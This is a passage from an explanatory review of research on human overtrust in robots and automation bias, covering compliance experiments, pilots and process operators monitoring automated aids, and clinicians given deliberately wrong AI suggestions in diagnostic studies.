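A participant and the robot would be expected to disagree half the time only if one of them was guessing. Participants who knew they were doing better than chance could therefore have worked out that the robot was guessing. But 12 rounds are too few to make this inference reliable. If a participant was right 65% of the time and the robot 90%, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance of them disagreeing in at least 6 of 12 rounds. Participants were also unsure of themselves. Their initial confidence averaged about 55 out of 100, and those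 who gave way had been less confident than those who held firm.

By the definitions used here, this is clearly overtrust but less clearly overreliance. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although the robot was answering at random. Yet they had little evidence that it was unreliable beyond its statement that it could be wrong. People were also somewhat selective about which answers they changed, and were less likely to reverse one that had been right. They were more reluctant to give up a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was an enemy.

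In the laboratory, people reversed their answers just as often when a life-sized humanoid robot was in the room as when it was projected on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues describe earlier work by Bainbridge and colleagues that found a difference: people were more likely to follow a robot's suggestion to throw books in the trash if it was physically present. This may be because an odd favour is harder to refuse when the one asking is in front of you, while judging a photograph depends more on who seems likely to be right. But *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* found only weak effects of physical presence in a task that did involve social pressure, in which a human or robot coach urged people to continue a tedious search when they wanted to stop. People obeyed the robots for up to 11 minutes, though less than they obeyed a human.

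### Why compliance may not be trust

All of these experiments observe an act, and several treat it as trust. Booth and colleagues, for example, count every entry by their robot as overtrust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, instead asked people, "Why did you comply?" and took care not to suggest trust as the answer. They showed 46 people videos of either a human-like robot or a small wheeled one giving an instruction, and put the same situations to 50 others online. This is the share who said they would comply:

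| Robot's instruction | Human-like robot, video | Small robot, video | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow me to the fire assembly point | 93% | 79% | 94% |
| Put your ID on my back | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Unplug that cleaning robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% | 32% |

Some participants mentioned trust, but many gave other reasons. In the fire, people felt they had no alternative, and one wrote that "my only option is to follow". Others made up a purpose for the robot, such as checking visitors for security reasons, or were reminded of clever robots in *Star Wars*. The human-like robot's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, while some people complied with the small one because it was cute. Compliance also rose when people knew who had sent the robot. When Weerawardhana and colleagues said that a security guard had deployed it, the share of online participants willing to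 hand over their ID rose from 26% to 38%.

Other experiments point to curiosity, politeness and deference to the experimenter as further reasons people comply. In the maze studies, people stayed with a bad guide out of curiosity, and politeness may have influenced people in the staged fire. At the dormitory, one student said she had let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. In a street study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), nine passers-by said they had enjoyed helping a robot that was unsure what to do, and some of them felt "important" or "powerful".

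Deference to the experimenter is the hardest motive to rule out in a laboratory. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, a follow-up paper by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, sorted participants' explanations for what they had done in the house. Of the 40 people, 26 said they had just followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode", and 8 mentioned that it was an experiment. More may have had this in mind, because nobody asked them about it directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and a few brought up Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of those experiments and found that 43.6% of 740 people went to the maximum voltage. Given that level of obedience to an experimenter, it isn't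 surprising that a robot in a university's house can get people to water a plant with orange juice.

Weerawardhana and colleagues also argue that an act shows trust only if the person feels both at risk and free to refuse, a condition they take from Lee and See. By this test, the fire gives people little sense of choice, and the cable little sense of risk. Only the request for ID clearly meets both conditions, and most people refused it. This seriously challenges the idea that people generally overtrust robots, but these participants were imagining what they would do. Such predictions depend heavily on how researchers present the scene, which is why the answers about the cable ranged from 32% to 88%.

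*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that a standard measure of people's general disposition to trust did not accurately predict whether they would follow a robot's advice. Their behaviour in early rounds was a better predictor.

### Which results still point to trust

The drone experiments offer the best evidence that people follow robots out of trust rather than politeness or obedience. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed, and they gained more confidence when it agreed. Politeness or obedience would not obviously produce this pattern. Holbrook and colleagues also tested a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box and did not react to the participant's choice. People still reversed 65% of their answers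 when it disagreed, compared with 68% for the talking humanoid, so few can have changed their answers to spare the robot's feelings. But participants gave their ratings after the task, so some may have decided that the robot was intelligent because they had just followed it. No version had a human give the same random advice, so the experiments don't show whether people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a stranger.

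The Hertfordshire experiment is poor evidence of overtrust. Its central finding, that people thought less of the faulty robot but complied anyway, suggests that something other than trust drove the compliance. The same problem affects *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), in which many people followed a home healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory, even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. The paper calls this overtrust, but it also suggests that following the robot took less effort. The Hertfordshire experiment still shows that a low opinion of a robot may not stop people from doing what it asks.

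Researchers can reduce deference to the experimenter by separating the request from the experiment. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), the researchers told participants that the experiment was over. While participants waited for their course credit, a robot came in with a tablet and invited them to fill in a 300-question survey. The researchers counted how many questions participants agreed to answer. Participants could still guess that the robot belonged to the laboratory.

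The dormitory experiment avoids this difficulty because the students didn't know they were in a study, but it provides less evidence of what they believed. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38), but they gave these ratings afterwards, and helping may itself raise trust. In the street study, ten people said they trusted the robot more after helping it. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as believing that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. The bomb cases fit this definition especially badly, because a student who really thought the robot might be a bomb did not believe it was safe.

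Still, 16 of 21 students who were alone let in an unknown robot carrying a camera and a box of cookies. The risk to the building was the same whether they trusted the robot, felt sorry for it or wanted a video.

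## Why do people stop checking automated systems?

Students at a dormitory door had no easy way to check what a robot told them, but pilots and control-room operators can usually check their computers against the readings on the panel in front of them. Pilots and operators still follow wrong instructions and overlook problems that the computer has missed. Politeness and curiosity can hardly explain this, so psychologists who study aviation and industrial control have looked mainly at attention.

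### A flight task with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 students on the same simulated flight task, half with a computer aid and half without. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

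The aid announced events and recommended a response. It gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told participants that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

People with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce (omission errors), while people without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, people followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges or the map contradicted it (commission errors). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented this as alarming for cockpit design, and the experiment's published abstract states that people without the aid did better. But Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, also gives average scores for all 100 events, and the group with the aid did better on these.

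| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures. People without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

The aid helped students get about 11 more responses right but led them to get about 6 others wrong. Someone who followed every recommendation and did nothing else would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to what the machine could do alone. They had accurate gauges and could in principle have scored 100.

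Participants relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability, which they later put at about 82% when it was really 94%. It is therefore hard to call this overtrust in the sense of too high an opinion of the machine. Those who said that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, made more errors of both kinds (correlations between 0.44 and 0.66). Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. Suspicion may have made them careful, or they may have thought the aid was often wrong because they caught more of its mistakes.

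Skitka gave Aviation Today several possible reasons. People like shortcuts, they slack off when they share a job, and they tend to defer to a computer that seems more expert than they are. If sharing a job with a computer makes people slack off, adding a human partner may not help, and it didn't in a follow-up experiment with 144 students. Pairs made as many errors as people working alone, although the "co-pilot" also had up to 75 multiplication problems to do. Printing "Verify" beside every instruction didn't help either. Teaching people about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6 but left omission errors unchanged, perhaps because a wrong instruction still reminds people to check and a missing one doesn't.

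### Professional pilots

Professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

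Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether holding pilots accountable would make them more careful. It had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the experiment had held them accountable. Feeling accountable may not be the cause, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

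When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" signs that had not been there. Their accounts are therefore unreliable evidence of what they had checked.

### Watching a machine for failures

Skitka's students had an aid that told them what to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied the simpler job of monitoring an automated system. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand. A computer monitored the aircraft's systems and corrected malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed. The computer's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

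After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the computer's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. In a second experiment without the steering and fuel tasks, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so boredom alone can't explain the first result.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, gives more detail. Of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, the more reliable computer caught 14 and the less reliable one caught 9, leaving the rest for the person to find. The variable-reliability group soon caught over 80% of the failures, but the constant-reliability group's detection stayed low. When the computer stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

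People whose computer always missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did not perform significantly differently from people whose computer always missed 2. The sample was small, so the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Still, the computer that missed 7 failed about every 90 seconds, so it can't have seemed reliable to anyone who was watching it. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constancy from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first encounter it and repetition confirms that opinion.

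### The attentional account

In their 2010 review of such findings, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency and most automation bias to the same shift of attention.

1. The system works properly for a while, and the operator comes to expect this.
2. Other tasks compete for the operator's attention.
3. The operator looks less often, or less carefully, at the raw data, meaning the gauges and readings on which the system's output depends.
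4. The system eventually fails, and the operator misses it.
5. Failures are rare and many do no visible harm, so the operator gets little correction. The effort saved rewards the habit, which some psychologists call "learned carelessness".

The 1993 experiments support the claim about competing tasks. They also reproduced the lack of correction, perhaps unintentionally, because in both flight tasks a gauge reset itself after ten seconds if nobody dealt with it. The claim that a long run of good performance makes people check less has more mixed support, as later experiments by Manzey's group show.

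### Not looking, not seeing and not believing

A person can follow a wrong instruction because they never looked at the contrary information, looked but didn't take it in, or understood it but gave it less weight than the computer's advice. Skitka's scores can't separate these cases because they don't record whether someone looked at a gauge.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, after a long training session and a test. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the software recorded exactly what each person checked. An aid diagnosed faults for 42 of the students, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times and then wrong once.

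Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only 1 of the 14 without an aid got that fault wrong. Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. People were more likely to skip a check if it took more work, completing about 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex.

The other 11 had opened everything they needed and still agreed with the aid. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings didn't fit, but those who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. This suggests they looked at the readings without taking them in, though they might also have noticed the conflict and quickly dismissed it.

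The researchers ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to try to settle this. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not clearly say why.

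Eleven people is a small sample for classifying human error. The students' poor recall also doesn't prove that they misperceived the readings, because they may have seen the right value and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis, much as the pilots recalled signs that weren't there. But only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall the readings they had checked, so ordinary forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

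The students here rarely discounted the evidence knowingly, probably because the readings were clear and they knew how to interpret them. People seem to do this more often when their own evidence is weak. In the drone experiments, for example, the people who deferred to a robot had only glimpsed each photograph, so they had some reason to doubt themselves. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Those pilots may have noticed the feel and discounted it, or they may never have taken it in.

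These differences affect how the errors can be prevented. A rule requiring operators to open every reading would have helped only 7 of the 18 students in the first experiment.

The second experiment also varied how long the aid had worked before it failed. If good performance steadily erodes checking, more students should accept a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, but only 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Seeing even one earlier failure mattered more. Of the students who had seen one, 2 of 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 who had not. Manzey and colleagues point out that these habits develop over months or years in real jobs, but have to be produced within a few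 hours in a laboratory.

### Why a better machine can be harder to watch

Suppose malfunctions come as often as they did in the 1992 experiment, so that 1,000 occur in a little over ten hours. The next table shows what would happen if people paid less attention as the aid improved. The rates at which the person catches failures are invented.

| Aid catches | Left for the person | Time between failures of the aid | Person catches | Missed by both |
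|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 6 minutes | 80% | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 hour | 50% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10 hours | 10% | 0.9 |

People miss nine in ten of the best aid's failures, compared with one in five of the worst aid's. The best aid is still worth having because far fewer malfunctions get through overall. But improving an aid can let more malfunctions through if people's attention drops faster than the aid improves. For example, an aid that catches 95% of 1,000 malfunctions leaves 50 for the person to catch. If the person catches fewer than 60% of those, more than 20 get through, compared with 20 for the 90% aid.

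No experiment described above tested aids this reliable over such long periods. One reason to expect attention to fall comes from older research on vigilance. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited that research to claim that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. In the example, even a 99% reliable aid fails only once an hour.

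Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mostly about chemical plants and other process industries. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One of those tasks is monitoring a system that was installed because it does the job better than they can. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the computer decides faster and on more information than a person can handle, because the person can't check its decisions as it makes them.

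The obvious remedies have problems too. An alarm can monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as Manzey's students did when checking with a mouse. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to manage, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

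Operators who notice a failure may no longer be able to deal with it. Manual skill fades without practice, and a person who has only been monitoring lacks a detailed sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that sense. An automated system hands over control when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

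More than three decades later, Strauch judged in *Ironies of Automation* (2017) that these problems were still unresolved. Strauch had by then retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's criticism to her own field, human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It argues that the field treats variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of its usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

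Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Adaptive automation, a related idea, moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled experiments on adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But lower workload does not by itself mean that people check the machine more.

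### When checking less is sensible

A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even an operator who checks as often as the system warrants will sometimes miss one. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would look. Assuming that a check always finds the failure, it is worth making if

chance of failure × loss from a missed failure > cost of the check

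Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and a missed failure wastes 10 minutes. A check saves 30 seconds on average if the system fails in 1 case out of 20, but only 6 seconds, less than the check takes, if it fails in 1 out of 100. Someone who stops checking at the lower failure rate will miss the failure when it comes and will look careless in hindsight. But if a missed failure could bring down an aircraft, checking is worthwhile even when failures are extremely rare.

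Manzey's students behaved partly as this argument predicts. Over time they opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, but kept opening about 94% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues describe this as optimisation. Checking less did not harm the students' diagnoses while the aid was right.

The monitoring experiments fit this explanation less well. People whose computer always missed 7 of 16 malfunctions had more reason to look than people in the variable group, whose computer missed 4.5 on average, because they had more to find. Still, neglecting the malfunctions was partly reasonable, since the experimenters had asked everyone to focus on steering and fuel, and a missed malfunction had no lasting effect. People also have good reason to keep watching a machine whose reliability keeps changing. The behaviour of Skitka's students is harder to defend, because they could have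 used the attention they saved to steer better, but they did not steer significantly better than people without an aid.

The time a check takes is also an excuse only for people who don't look. The 11 students who opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis had already spent that time.

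## Do trained professionals follow wrong advice?

The students who looked after Manzey's space capsule had a few hours of training. Doctors have years of training and should find it easier to notice a wrong recommendation. To test this, researchers have given professionals advice containing deliberate mistakes. Radiologists in one experiment mostly followed it, while dermatologists in another ignored nearly all the advice, including the good advice.

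### Radiologists and a pretend AI

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were given suggestions and told they came from an AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, covers the results for radiologists at three levels of experience.

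| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites the experiment as evidence that even the most experienced readers show automation bias.

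However, the two columns describe different mammograms rather than the same ones read with and without help, so the gap between them combines the benefit of right suggestions, the harm of wrong ones and any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

In a Swedish experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary-care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums. They assessed all the photographs alone, then immediately did so again in a new order, this time with made-up AI probabilities. These probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for 3.

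Good advice from the AI raised participants' accuracy from 67% to 83%, while bad advice, given on three photographs, lowered it from 41% to 25%. Participants did worse on those three photographs even without advice, so anyone who saw only the assisted answers might have blamed bad advice for the whole 58-point gap between 83% and 25%, when it accounted for 16 points. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI, because good advice was six times as common as bad.

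Studies usually find that clinicians do better, on average, with AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that 76 of 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI reported a benefit, although many took place in controlled settings and relatively few measured patient outcomes.

The 30% error rate is another reason not to apply the mammography figures to a hospital. The figures measure how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, but the harm to patients also depends on how often suggestions are wrong. Based on the figures in the table, a very experienced radiologist would rate 71% of mammograms correctly if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, but 80% if 5% were.

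This calculation assumes that radiologists respond to wrong suggestions the same way no matter how rare they are, which may not be true. A radiologist who noticed several mistakes among 40 mammograms had reason to become suspicious, much as Manzey's students were harder to mislead once they had seen their aid fail. Radiologists using a system that hardly ever errs would not get that warning.

Simulated mistakes may also differ from real ones. A real system is likely to fail on unusual or unclear images, which a radiologist may find hard too, while an experimenter can attach a wrong suggestion to any image. It is unclear which kind of mistake would mislead more people. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without, so the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is poor evidence that AI makes screening worse.

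### Physicians with a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues studied a task that involves more reasoning in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

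The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against them, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps. Reviewers awarded points for each part without knowing which group the physician was in.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 points. The 14-point difference that Qazi and colleagues report is a statistical model's adjusted estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The gap was a little larger for choosing the single most likely diagnosis, with raw averages of 90.5% and 76.1% and an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

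These averages cover all six cases, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 23 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the physicians given flawed recommendations may have done worse than they would have alone, or about the same.

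### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information of any kind misleads people, so the trial doesn't isolate automation bias. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also start looking for signs that fit it. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, describes research in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. Perhaps the physicians in Pakistan would have responded the same way to suggestions from any source.

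Two more groups of physicians would be needed to test whether believing the advice came from a machine affected scores. Both would be told that a human specialist wrote the recommendations, but one would receive the same flawed version and the other the error-free version. Researchers could then compare the drop in score between these groups with the drop under ChatGPT's name. Suppose flawed text lowers scores by 12 points when physicians think ChatGPT wrote it. If it also lowers them by 12 points when they think a specialist wrote it, the belief that a machine wrote it had no effect. If it lowers them by only 4 points under the specialist's name, that belief accounts for the other 8.

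The registration lists no such group. A follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also gave everyone ChatGPT's recommendations, so it doesn't answer the question either.

Changing only the name on the advice would still not show whether physicians follow a chatbot's text because it reads well. Chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right, and identical text would be equally fluent under both names. Researchers would therefore count the effect of fluency as ordinary persuasion, even if few human colleagues write like that.

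The seriousness of the objection depends on how "automation bias" is defined. A physician who accepts a planted error despite the findings in the case meets the definition used here, whatever the reason. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu want evidence that the automation is the reason. The reason makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for prevention, because a course about AI would address the wrong problem if physicians defer to confident suggestions from any source.

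Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made the missing comparison between algorithmic and human advice, though not with physicians. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Those told that an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those told that a human expert had. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

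This is good evidence that civil servants do not defer to algorithms more than to human experts, at least for that kind of judgement. They may still follow both too often, so the finding does not show that they recognise wrong advice.

The content of the advice could matter more than its source. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm that treated families claiming childcare benefits unfairly.

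*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, in which Dutch police officers also trusted and followed recommendations more when these matched their own intuition. Such professionals may well reject a bad recommendation that seems odd to them, but they will also tend to accept one that repeats their own mistake and reject one that would have corrected it.

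### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) reports the strongest contrary evidence from medicine, an online experiment with 223 dermatologists in Germany who had about 15 years of experience on average. They judged 24 pictures of skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign". After each judgement, they saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. By design, it was wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures.

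Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. Had they simply copied the AI, it would have been 79%.

The experiment used the measures of relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance described at the start. Hedman and colleagues published similar counts for their eardrum photographs, and the two sets of doctors could hardly be more different:

| | Dermatologists | Eardrum study |
|---|---|---|
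| Started right, got wrong advice, stayed right | 487 of 569 (86%) | 148 of 322 (46%) |
| Started wrong, got right advice, switched to the right answer | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | half or more |

The dermatologists were good at resisting wrong advice but bad at accepting right advice. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 82 times, but kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,245 times. Ignoring good advice caused about 15 times as many errors as following bad advice. This is algorithm aversion in people who had good reason to listen, because the AI was better at the task than they were and they had been told it was 80% accurate.

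The scoring slightly exaggerates the dermatologists' resistance to the AI's advice. A slider left near the middle counted as wrong, even if the dermatologist had moved it towards the AI's position. But the average shift was only about a tenth of the distance to that position, so they did give the advice little weight. The researchers also chose the AI's mistakes without regard to difficulty. Some may have looked absurd to a specialist and made the rest of its advice less credible.

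Physicians can also fail to benefit from a chatbot. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Distrust may not fully explain why physicians with GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, since some may have asked it poor questions.

One likely reason the results vary so much is that some professionals had to answer before seeing the AI's advice and others didn't. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer and saw the AI's immediately afterwards. Qazi's physicians could read ChatGPT's recommendation before deciding. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred noticeably more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming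 their own judgement. Order can't be the whole explanation, because Hedman's participants also answered alone first and still changed many of their answers. But they went through all 21 photographs before starting again, and may not have remembered their first answers.

### What predicts following?

Experience usually reduces the damage from wrong advice. The clearest case comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI marks. The next table shows how often they correctly rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had raised a false alarm, along with the results for the three misleading eardrum photographs.

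| Task | Experience | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| | Very experienced | 63% | 63% |
| Eardrums | Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| | Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| | 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| | 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

On the brain scans, all three groups did about equally well alone, and false alarms had no effect on the most experienced readers. That looks like real resistance to wrong advice, but there were only 30 readings per group, and nine readers are very few to split into three groups.

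In the eardrum results, however, doctors with 11 or more years of experience lost 20 points, as much as anyone, and finished ahead mainly because they had started ahead. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often, and students did lose about half of their right answers. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment may also have started ahead, so their 45.5% might owe as much to skill as to scepticism.

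Experience can also make people discount advice without making them better at the task. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, yet working alone, those with over five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for their junior colleagues. According to a literature summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, algorithm aversion is strongest among highly expert decision-makers. An expert who rejects advice therefore protects patients only if the expert knows something the system has missed.

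The effect of difficulty is less clear. People may rely more on advice when they are unsure, and Hedman's participants were less confident about the three photographs with misleading advice even before they saw the advice. But in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), an experiment with 59 nurses and 9 physicians, participants trusted the AI less on cases they considered difficult. Perhaps they assumed that these cases would also be difficult for the AI.

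Lower trust did not reliably lead to rejection. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected 112 of 680 right ones. The participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own credentials, and most were nurses judging diagnoses, which is not usually their job. Still, the gap between what they believed and what they did resembles that in the robot experiments. Like the participants in those experiments, they may have had no better guidance to follow.

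Experience and difficulty may matter partly because they affect whether a professional can check the advice. A false alarm on a brain scan points to a particular artery, which the reader can inspect. Some of the false alarms marked harmless variations in anatomy, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. An experienced reader may recognise such a variation on sight, while a novice may see only an odd shape that a computer has flagged and have almost no way to check it.

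Advice can also prompt professionals to check something they otherwise would not have. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing a mammogram rating after seeing AI output. In some cases the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and in about as many they trusted the AI more than themselves. A count of changed ratings does not distinguish between these reasons. When trainees kept their rating but became more confident, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

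None of these experiments varied only how easy the advice was to check, so the evidence that checking matters comes from comparing quite different tasks. In the eardrum study, participants had little to check the advice against. The specialists who set the correct diagnoses had pressure measurements of each ear and the child's clinical details. Participants had one photograph for 30 seconds and a one-line description that was the same for every child. In a clinic with the right equipment, they could also have tested how the eardrum moved. Participants were right 64% of the time alone and the pretend AI was right 86% of the time, so following its advice was reasonable, even on the three photographs where it was wrong.

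## What happens outside the laboratory?

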